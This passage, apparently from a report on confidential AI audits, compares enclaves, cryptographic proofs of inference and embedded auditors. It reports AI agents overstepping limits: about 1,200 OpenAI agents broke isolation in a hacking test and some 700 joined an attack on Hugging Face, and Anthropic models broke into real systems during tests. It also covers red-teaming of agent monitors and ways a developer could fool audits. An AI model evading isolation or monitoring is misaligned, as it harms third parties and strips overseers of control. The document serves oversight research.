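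Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme can give two different models the same hash. For instance, a developer might hash its weights as one long list to hide the architecture. The list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 could represent a table with two rows or one with three, and the two tables would produce different results. The software may also check the hash too early, before it compresses the weights for use. The scheme has to specify the layout of the weights and check them in the form the model uses.

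A stronger remedy is to attest the deployed service, as *Attestable Audits* proposed. Gloria Z notes that Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already offer private AI services built on enclaves, so this is commercially realistic. A public log of approved versions would make it harder to secretly give one customer a different version. However, the developer or its cloud company permanently holds the machines that run the service, which gives it far more opportunity for a physical attack than a single audit would. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large models, explicitly excludes physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another.

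The developer could also run an unapproved model on a different machine. Random rechecking might catch this. The developer would commit to a sealed record of every answer as the service produced it, and an auditor would pick some at random for an enclave to recompute with the audited model. If a proportion *f* of the answers came from a different model and the auditor checked *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one would be

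1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of answers are substituted, checking 300 gives the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are substituted, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. This assumes that recomputing a substituted answer always reveals the substitution and that the record is complete, so someone has to make sure that all traffic passes through the system that keeps the record.

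Gloria Z also suggests having a GPU perform a quick calculation on the approved weights. A GPU with another model in its memory couldn't load the approved one in time to answer. So far, researchers have tried verification methods of this general kind only on small models. The next section covers cryptographic proofs that could tie each answer to a particular model.

The auditor can also open an ordinary customer account, send the live service some questions that don't need to stay secret, and compare the answers with those from the enclave. This check is inexpensive and needs no new technology. A large difference in refusal rates would justify an investigation. The check would miss subtle changes, and it can't test models that only the developer's staff use.

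Internal use is the hardest part to check, because the people using the model work for the company under audit. Gloria Z calculates how much computation a small gap in the records could hide. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 1% of the capacity is 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. At that rate, a hidden training run would take about 116 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty on AI. To rule this out, an auditor would have to account for nearly every chip, perhaps by comparing the developer's records with the building's power use and network traffic, which is a much larger task than auditing one model.

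### An enclave as one layer

Defenders of enclaves reply that an enclave doesn't have to be unbreakable, because other safeguards surround it. ANSSI has criticized enclaves but takes this view, and still advises cloud customers to turn the protection on. Gloria Z notes that cameras and locked cages deter physical attacks in ordinary circumstances. An audit contract could also require vetted technicians, a log of everyone who approaches the server, and heavy penalties for tampering.

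An enclave on a guarded server protects the auditor's questions better than an ordinary API, whose logs can expose them by accident. To get the questions out of the enclave, someone would have to take control of its software and probably get past the guards too.

The reply is less convincing for the weights of the most dangerous models, which a foreign intelligence service might try to steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends enclaves for such weights, but only if they are protected against physical attack. Intel and AMD say they don't provide that protection. A developer therefore has good reason to refuse to send those weights to an auditor's building, but much less reason to refuse an enclave on its own premises, where the weights already are.

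## Cryptographic proofs and computation on encrypted data

Cryptography offers several ways to run part of an audit without trusting a chip or the people with access to it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the test on its own computers and then proves to anyone who asks that a particular secret model gave a particular answer. With multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption, the developer can run its model on questions it can't read. For years all of these methods were far too slow for large models, but in 2026 this stopped being true of zero-knowledge proofs.

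### Fixing a model without showing it

Most of these methods start with a commitment, a short string that the developer calculates from its weights and publishes. A commitment has to be binding, so that the developer can't later find different weights that match it, and hiding, so that nobody can learn the weights from it. An ordinary hash is binding but not always hiding. If a developer published the hash of every document in its training data, a newspaper could hash its own articles and look for matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number *r* before hashing:

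*C* = Hash(*data* ‖ *r*)

Outsiders who don't know *r* can't test guesses about the data. The developer can later give the data and *r* to an inspector, who recalculates *C*.

For something as large as a model, the developer splits the weights into pieces, hashes each piece, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains. To reveal one piece out of a million, it shows that piece and about 20 hashes, which are enough to check the piece against the published string.

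A commitment alone does not establish the quality of a model or the honesty of its developer. A developer could commit to a safer model than the one it sells, or to a file of random numbers. The commitment becomes useful when something links it to the model's answers.

### From a model to a proof

In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the developer shows that it knows weights *W* which match the commitment *C* and which turn the question *x* into the answer *y*. It reveals nothing else about *W*. The procedure goes roughly like this:

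1. The developer rewrites the model as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number *p*, so results wrap around when they reach *p*, as hours do on a clock.
2. It runs the circuit on the question, records every intermediate number, and commits to the record.
3. It receives random numbers and has to answer questions about the record that depend on them. In practice a hash of everything committed so far supplies these numbers, so the developer can't choose them and no auditor has to be present.
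4. Anyone can check the answers against the commitments, then or years later.

Checking can be much quicker than computing because random tests expose errors cheaply. Suppose the developer claims that two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, multiply to give *D*. Each has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way would take about 69 billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers, *v*, and test whether

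*A* · (*B* · *v*) = *D* · *v*

This takes about 50 million. If any entry of *D* is wrong, the two sides match with probability at most 1/*p*. In this simple version, the checker has to see all three tables. Modern proof systems apply a similar idea to the whole computation, and the checker sees only commitments and a few values that the developer has masked with random numbers.

### Why rounding is expensive

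A circuit of additions and multiplications has no natural way to divide, compare two numbers or round one off, and a language model rounds constantly. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe one solution. To prove that *b* is *a*/*c* rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer also supplies a remainder *r*, and the circuit checks that

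2*a* + *c* = 2*c* · *b* + *r*, where 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*

For 7/3, the correct answer is 2, with a remainder of 5, since 14 + 3 = 12 + 5. A developer who claimed the answer was 3 would need a remainder of −1, which breaks the rule.

The equation takes little computation to prove, but the condition on *r* takes more, because "less than" is neither an addition nor a multiplication. The circuit must look *r* up in a table of permitted values, and the proof must cover every lookup. Exponentials, which a model needs to turn scores into probabilities, also require tables. More precision requires bigger tables. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved one training step of a small image classifier on one picture, each extra bit of precision nearly doubled the proving time, from 47.5 seconds at 12 bits to 328.3 seconds at 15. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds in every case.

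At each layer, a language model compares every token with all the earlier ones and turns the resulting scores into probabilities, so the number of lookups grows with the square of the text's length. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), this step took 56–64% of the proving time for models with one to two billion parameters.

The wrapping arithmetic also gives a dishonest prover a way to cheat. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime *p* of about 2<sup>31</sup>, because small numbers make the prover fast. But 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can add up to 2<sup>29</sup>, and a sum that passed *p* would wrap around to a wrong value that still satisfied the equations. The system therefore has to prove that no number gets that large.

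### From image classifiers to 400 billion parameters

The early systems handled small models. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' ZkAudit could audit a simple recommender system for as little as $10 and an image classifier for $108. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, combined proofs for many individual answers into a certificate that a model with secret weights had reached a stated score on a public test. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no back-and-forth.)

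Sun and colleagues applied the technique to large language models with zkLLM, also in 2024. zkLLM took roughly 15 minutes to prove one run of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on 2,048 tokens, according to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter version.

The largest system so far is FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. It is fast partly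 because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and the prover does work only for those.

Solberg's Sable, from the same month, proves a smaller model but much longer texts.

| System | Model | Text proved | Proving time | Size of proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as measured in 2026 | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Not given | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
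| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 221–226 s for all 24 | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s on 24 processor threads, 21 s on one |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s on one core |

These speeds were measured on different hardware and text lengths, so they don't rank the systems fairly. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), for example, reports almost nine minutes for GPT-2 Large on only 16 tokens, but that was on ordinary processors instead of a GPU. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that nobody can review a system's security if its makers publish speeds without naming the proof method.

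Anthropic published FlashProve's method and code, and stated its security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. The program that produces the proofs has no formal verification. A mistake there shouldn't let a developer fool a correct checker, but it could leak the weights, because that program handles them.

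### What a test of 1,000 prompts would cost

Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve takes 221–226 seconds per batch of 24 short prompts on one H100. An auditor with 1,000 such prompts would need 42 batches, which would take about 2.6 hours. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but the developer does this only once for about 16 million requests. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the whole job would cost about $10.

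The proofs would take up 19 GB, and checking them one at a time would take 4.7 hours on a 24-thread computer. A single thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so checking 24 at once might cut the total to about 15 minutes if the computer has enough memory.

With Sable, a test of 1,000 prompts of 4,096 tokens each would take about 26 hours, cost $64 at Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents per prompt, and produce 141 GB of proofs. However, the proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. Nineteen tests of this size would produce that many, so Sable currently suits only models whose weights are already public.

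The computation that proofs require is therefore no longer a serious objection to using them in an audit. It is still a serious objection to proving every answer a developer's service gives, because FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, whereas an enclave adds only a few percent in ordinary use. A regulator could instead have the developer prove a small random sample of its answers, much like the random rechecking described earlier.

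FlashProve's limits matter more than its price. Each request can have at most 1,024 tokens, including the answer, and a model that reasons before it answers can easily write more than that. Solberg also points out that by default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check how the program picked among the possible tokens. If the developer cuts a reply short, the shortened reply passes as complete, so an auditor could miss a dangerous second paragraph.

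Sable covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop. When the model picks its tokens partly at random, the picks follow from a number that the auditor helps to set. Otherwise, a developer could choose its own random numbers and rerun a prompt until the model happened to refuse.

Neither system hides the questions from the developer, which has to feed them to the model. The auditor can protect the current test by sending the questions only after the developer has published its commitment, when it is too late to change the model. The developer can still use the questions to train its next model to pass.

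### The model in the proof and the model in use

FlashProve and Sable both prove an integer version of the model, because the floating-point arithmetic that models normally use rounds differently depending on the order in which a GPU adds its numbers. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The figure for FlashProve was 91–93%. A single different token can change the rest of an answer, so an auditor who relies on such a proof is testing a model that is similar but not identical to the one customers use.

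The developer could remove the discrepancy by serving the integer version to everyone. Solberg's software for this ran about as fast as a common 8-bit version for one user, and at 79% of that version's speed for 32 users. On standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points below the originals. Developers compete over differences that small, so they may be unwilling to serve the integer version.

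*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the real service unchanged and checking samples of its computation. The system records the model's intermediate numbers as it answers, commits to them, and afterwards proves that a random selection of steps was correct to within normal rounding error. The chance of catching a cheat follows the same formula as in random rechecking.

By default, Song's system looks for cheating that affects at least half of the work, and takes 105 samples from each of three pools. Ten samples would catch such a cheat 99.9% of the time, but a developer can generate proofs privately and throw away the failures. Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts. With 105 samples, the chance that any of them would succeed is only about 2<sup>−41</sup>.

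The default was designed to catch companies that save money by substituting a cheaper model, and it accepts a reply in which the developer has replaced just under half of the tokens. This makes it a poor fit for a safety audit, because a developer could replace the first few words of a harmful answer with "I'm sorry, but", and the model would probably continue the refusal. Lowering the limit to 10% takes about 6.6 times as much work and still wouldn't reliably catch a change of a few words. The system is also at an early stage. Its main demonstration used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

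*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that opens one random path through the model and takes a few milliseconds, where zkLLM took more than six minutes. But the checker sees the activations and weights along that path, so each check reveals some of the weights a developer may want to protect.

### Proofs about training

ZkAudit can also prove how a model was trained. The developer commits to every example in its training data, and a public source of random numbers fixes the order in which the examples are used. The developer then proves each training step and publishes a commitment to the final weights. Later, someone can propose any calculation on the data or the weights, such as a search for a copyrighted photograph, and the developer returns the result with a proof.

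This addresses a weakness of enclaves, which can't detect whether a developer has left out the most damaging records. If the developer left some training data out of the commitment, the committed data wouldn't produce the committed weights, and the proof would fail. However, ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect tampering that occurred before the developer committed to the data.

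Proving time is the bigger problem. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training substantially harder to prove than inference, because training runs for a long time and each step depends on the last. *zkLLMPoT*, the most ambitious attempt to prove language-model training discussed here, took 131 seconds to prove the parts of the calculation it covers for 512 tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model. Large models train on trillions of tokens, and at that rate proving just one trillion would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware. Proofs can therefore cover selected steps of a large training run, but not all of it.

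### Questions the developer can't read

Multi-party computation lets several people calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. It solves the millionaires' problem without an enclave. Each side splits its secret number into two random-looking shares and gives one to the other side. Working modulo 11, the developer might split a weight of 3 into 8 and 6 (which add up to 14, or 3 after wrapping), and the auditor might split an input of 5 into 9 and 7. The developer keeps 8 and receives 9, while the auditor keeps 7 and receives 6. To add the two secrets, each side adds the shares it holds, which don't reveal the other's number. The developer gets 6 and the auditor gets 2, and these add up to 8, the right answer.

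Multiplication is harder because the product, (8 + 6) × (9 + 7), includes 8 × 7 and 6 × 9, and neither side holds both numbers in either pair. The two sides have to exchange more masked messages to compute it. Running a model involves billions of multiplications, plus rounding and comparisons, which are also hard to handle in proofs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) identifies this communication as a large part of the overhead.

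Distance between the two sides matters because each round of messages adds a delay. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer needs 50 rounds, and a message takes 20 milliseconds to arrive. The messages alone would then take about a minute per token. Processing many prompts together would spread this delay across them, but the two sides would have to send far more data in each round.

An audit also needs protection against participants who break the rules, which adds further overhead. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer image model this way could require 5 petabytes of messages, costing $450,000 in network fees. Training is much more demanding than answering questions, but the model is also tiny by current standards.

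With fully homomorphic encryption, the auditor encrypts the questions, the developer runs the model on the encrypted text, and only the auditor can decrypt the answers. A toy scheme shows how this can work. The auditor picks a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 1, the auditor adds a small odd number to a multiple of 101, such as 5 + 303 = 308 or 3 + 505 = 508. To encrypt a 0, the auditor uses a small even number instead. To decrypt, the auditor divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even.

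The developer can multiply 308 by 508 without knowing the secret and get 156,464. Dividing that by 101 leaves 15, which is odd, so the answer is 1, as it should be for 1 × 1. But the small numbers, which cryptographers call noise, multiply too. Multiplying by 308 twice more would raise the noise to 375. Because that is more than 101, the remainder becomes 72, and the auditor reads a 0 instead of a 1. Real schemes use enormous numbers and regularly run a slow procedure to reduce the noise. A model with many layers needs this procedure many times.

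Both methods protect the auditor's questions, which a proof doesn't, but neither shows which model the developer used. A developer that computes on encrypted questions could load a safer model, and the auditor would decrypt the answers without noticing the switch. To rule that out, the developer would have to prove that it ran the encrypted calculation with the committed weights, and generating that proof would add more computing time to a calculation that is already very slow.

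| Method | Are the weights hidden from the auditor? | Are the questions hidden from the developer? | Does it show that the committed model answered? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Yes | No | Yes, for an integer version | 1,024-token limit |
| Sable | Not after many proofs | No | Yes, for an integer version | Suits open models only |
| *FlashProve-Next* | Yes | No | Only up to a set share of errors | Tested mainly on very small models |
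| Multi-party computation | Yes | Yes | Not without an added proof | Huge volume of messages |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | Not without an added proof | Very slow computation |

In every row, the answers themselves can still give something away, as they can with an ordinary API.

### Choosing what to prove

Proofs work best when both sides can write down the question as a calculation before they start. Examples are a model's score on a fixed set of multiple-choice questions and whether a particular book appears word for word in the training data.

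Proofs are also a good way to show that customers are using the model the auditor tested. The developer commits to its weights once, then proves that both the audit answers and later answers to customers came from those weights. Unlike an attested service, this doesn't depend on hardware in the developer's building. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help regulators check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The proofs would not reveal a second model that the developer uses internally and never commits to.

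In principle, a proof could also cover the scores from a probe of the model's activations. The proof must already cover those activations, and the probe adds only a few multiplications. The auditor would learn the scores without seeing the activations, but would first have to train the probe, perhaps in an enclave.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks whose evidence must last, and enclaves or sampling where a system has to process a lot of data quickly. Proofs stay credible longer than attestations because they depend only on mathematics and on software that anyone can rerun. If someone later extracts a chip's signing key, readers may doubt old attestations from that chip.

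Cryptographic proofs are less suited to investigations, because an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know in advance which calculation will reveal it, and the developer has to run and prove each one the auditor wants to try. FlashProve takes about a minute for a single 1,024-token request, which is tolerable on its own, but the auditor still gets only the result of the calculation and none of the surrounding material that might suggest what to try next. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point about training data. Checking whether a dataset contains a given item can help to find copyright violations, but it probably isn't enough to find all the harmful material in the dataset.

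Like an attested score, a proven one is also worthless if the auditor asked poor questions.

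## Auditors on the developer's premises

A developer can also protect its secrets by having auditors work at its offices, in what is called an embedded assessment. The auditors stay for days or months with roughly the access of an employee, using internal systems, reading documents and questioning staff. The developer protects its secrets with company laptops, locked rooms and contracts instead of encryption. Nobody had tried this at a frontier AI company before March 2026, but auditors have now done it at least four times, always at Anthropic or OpenAI.

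### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

In the first case, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper led by Jacob Charnock, the attacks exposed several flaws that Anthropic hadn't known about, including one that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems.

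The second case followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another during a hacking test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions, including what instructions the agents had received, how they reasoned, and whether they hid what they were doing.

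| Subject | What the investigators could examine | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' records | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought; 1.2 million message-board entries | Similar message boards that agents used in training from May; the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity filters off | The internal prototype most involved in the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
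| Staff and systems | Conversations with nine researchers; extra datasets on request | OpenAI's infrastructure, except through those datasets |
| Wider questions | Whether the design of the hacking test contributed (added at OpenAI's request) | How the behaviour arose in training; whether it was part of a pattern; how well the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation worked |

The investigators planned to stay for two days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied a much fuller set. To check what was still missing, they picked 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

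This is a good way to detect missing records, which an enclave can't do by itself. A dishonest developer could still defeat it, because OpenAI supplied both sets of records and could have trimmed them to match. But that would be much harder to do convincingly with investigators in the building asking researchers how they had built the datasets.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. METR admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents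 hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day. METR hadn't seen that account in advance and wasn't asked to confirm it.

### What auditors learned from unpublished evidence

Auditors can learn a lot from confidential documents without working on the premises. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

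METR's next assessment of Anthropic went much further. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

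Access to the private evidence made a difference here too. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more definite than the private one. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

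Readers can't check most of this, so they have to take METR's word for the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a legitimate reason to redact passages that would help a rival build a better model, as the redacted measures of algorithmic progress probably would.

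Preparing for an audit can itself reveal incidents a developer has missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff later found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed, while they were collecting material to share with METR.

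### What the chief executives promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to give embedded auditors ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training and the finished models. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent auditors employee-like access too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also records general support, though not commitments, from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

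Anthropic has since begun to carry out its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team this access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

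These terms are narrower than those for METR's assessment of research speed. That report came out three weeks after the announcement, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. The first reports under the new terms will show whether the categories make much difference. They may not if "commercially sensitive" is one of them and Anthropic interprets it broadly.

At OpenAI, METR and Redwood have also completed a three-week exercise on monitoring internal agents. Bot Mutiny says they found vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting its live systems, though METR hasn't verified this. The exercise covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it gives little evidence of how OpenAI will carry out Altman's later promise.

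### Protecting secrets inside the building

An auditor on the premises will probably see more secrets than a remote one, and some of them by accident. The auditor may overhear a conversation, or a researcher may explain more than the question required. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes these protections:

- **Company devices.** Auditors work on computers that the developer manages, so the developer doesn't have to send access credentials or files to an outside network.
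- **Scoped permissions.** Auditors can open only the systems that the assessment requires. The developer logs what they do and can quickly cut off their access.
- **Screened notes.** Someone checks material before it leaves the building. Lawyers might review the auditors' notes, or a third party might hold them.
- **Confidentiality agreements.** Auditors promise not to disclose or misuse what they learn.
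- **Cooling-off periods.** Auditors have to wait before they can work for one of the developer's competitors.

Company devices and scoped permissions protect weights and training data well, because these are too large to memorise. For what Apollo calls concentrated secrets, the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements, cooling-off periods and keeping auditors away from teams whose work they don't need to see. The paper argues that, with strong enough restrictions, auditors could in some respects be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to go straight to a competitor.

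Cooling-off periods may be hard to enforce, though. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally voids contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. The paper's main precedents also address a somewhat different problem. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they take paid work from a bank they supervised, which discourages them from going easy on a future employer but doesn't stop them from taking one bank's secrets to another.

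Screening the auditors' notes raises the same problem as screening an enclave's outputs. If the developer's lawyers do the screening, they can prepare a defence early or argue that a damaging page is a trade secret. A neutral reviewer would therefore be better.

None of these measures fully protects the auditor's records from a court order. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report that a security consultant had written. A contract can require an auditor to warn the developer about such an order and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but the court can refuse.

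### How premises compare with enclaves

| | Auditors on the premises | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to weights and other bulk secrets | Low if device controls and logging work | Low if nobody attacks the hardware and output limits hold |
| Risk to ideas that fit in a few sentences | High, because auditors remember what they learn | Lower, because auditors see only the approved code and results |
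| Depth | Staff, records and live systems, with room to follow unexpected leads | Agreed calculations on whatever the developer loads |
| Independence | The developer supplies the data, can watch the work and may redact the report | The developer can't alter an approved test, but has to approve it first |
| Protection of the auditor's own tests | Weak, because the developer manages the computers and keeps the logs | Strong if the developer can't tamper with the machine |

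Auditors on the premises can investigate questions that nobody could have specified in advance. At OpenAI, the investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit, because new data and conversations with researchers had improved their understanding. An enclave would have been little help to them until they knew what to calculate.

The logs that protect the developer from a dishonest auditor also record the auditor's questions (last row of the table). METR analysed the Hugging Face transcripts mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, so OpenAI could presumably have read every request. This mattered little for secrecy because METR had no private test to protect, but it would matter a great deal to an auditor with secret questions, such as AVERI. Sol was also an awkward choice for the analysis because copies of it had used the agents' message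 board. METR says it took some time to catch errors in the AI analysis.

The obvious solution is to use both methods. An auditor could run secret tests in an enclave inside the developer's building and spend the rest of the time interviewing staff and reading records. The enclave can't check whether the developer loaded the right model or left out inconvenient documents, but the auditor could check both in person.

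### Inspectors in other industries

Courts, bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors regularly examine valuable secrets. The owners set the terms for how their secrets are handled, but they do not decide whether the inspection takes place.

| Field | Who sends the inspectors | How the owner's secrets stay protected |
|---|---|---|
| Patent lawsuits in the United States | The opposing side, under a court's rules | Reviewers read source code on a secured computer at the offices of the owner's lawyers; they can't copy it to another device, and someone logs each visit |
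| Banks in the euro area | The European Central Bank | Inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to the bank's systems; outside team members sign confidentiality agreements |
| Nuclear safeguards | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspectors visit agreed "strategic points"; officials of the inspected state can accompany them, and the state has to accept each inspector |

Source-code review in patent litigation is probably the best comparison for AI developers. Source code is a similar kind of secret to a training method, and the people who inspect it work for an opponent, often a direct competitor. Companies accept this because a judge can punish anyone who misuses the code. But these reviewers usually have a narrow question, such as whether a program uses a patented technique, while embedded auditors may need to look around before they know what to ask.

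Anthropic prefers to compare its arrangement with resident bank examiners. The American banking regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, which is a fair model for continuous access. However, a bank can't dismiss its examiners or decide which parts of their findings are confidential.

AI audits could borrow from nuclear safeguards, which limit what inspectors see. An inspector has to confirm that nuclear material is where a country says it is, and can do this at agreed points without touring the whole plant. An AI auditor who only needed to know how much computing power a training run used might read meters and scheduling records without seeing the training code. States also have a say over individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. A developer could have a similar right to object to an auditor with ties to a competitor, as long as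 it couldn't keep objecting until it got a friendly one.

### Was confidentiality ever the real obstacle?

Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders read raw chains of thought and internal reports, and Anthropic also let them read data on unreleased models, all without an enclave or a cryptographic proof. Many people infer from this that the confidentiality objection was a pretext and that developers could have admitted auditors years ago.

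Anthropic says the evidence it redacted from METR's report could help other developers move faster. It let METR see that evidence anyway, so it must have thought a contract and a company laptop were adequate protection. A developer that has done this can't easily argue that outsiders should never see such evidence. Trade secrecy alone is also hard to accept as the explanation for another decision. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. A rival would presumably learn less from that ratio than from the internal training metrics METR did see, while critics would be very interested in it. But METR hadn't reached any conclusion when Anthropic dropped the check, and there may have been an innocent reason.

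The reply is that each company chose METR, agreed the terms, and could refuse requests or decline to invite it again. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could turn down individual requests even during the autumn assessment, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR also needs good relations with developers to do its work, which gives it a strong reason to be discreet. An auditor imposed by law might be a firm the developer had never worked with, have weaker security, and have a duty to report to a regulator, so a developer could sincerely trust METR and still worry about that auditor.

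Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Mostly the same features make a developer comfortable having METR on its premises. A commenter on the OpenAI investigation, in the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested compelling companies to accept it after serious incidents.

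The guest argument is a good reason to be careful about who the auditors are and where their reports go, but a weaker reason to refuse compulsory audits altogether, because patent courts already make companies show their code to people they have good reason to distrust. The 2026 cases also leave part of the original objection untested, because in the published accounts no embedded auditor examined a closed model's weights or activations. A developer that worries mainly about those has not yet had to rely on a contract and a locked room to protect them.

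## Writing confidential access into a legal duty

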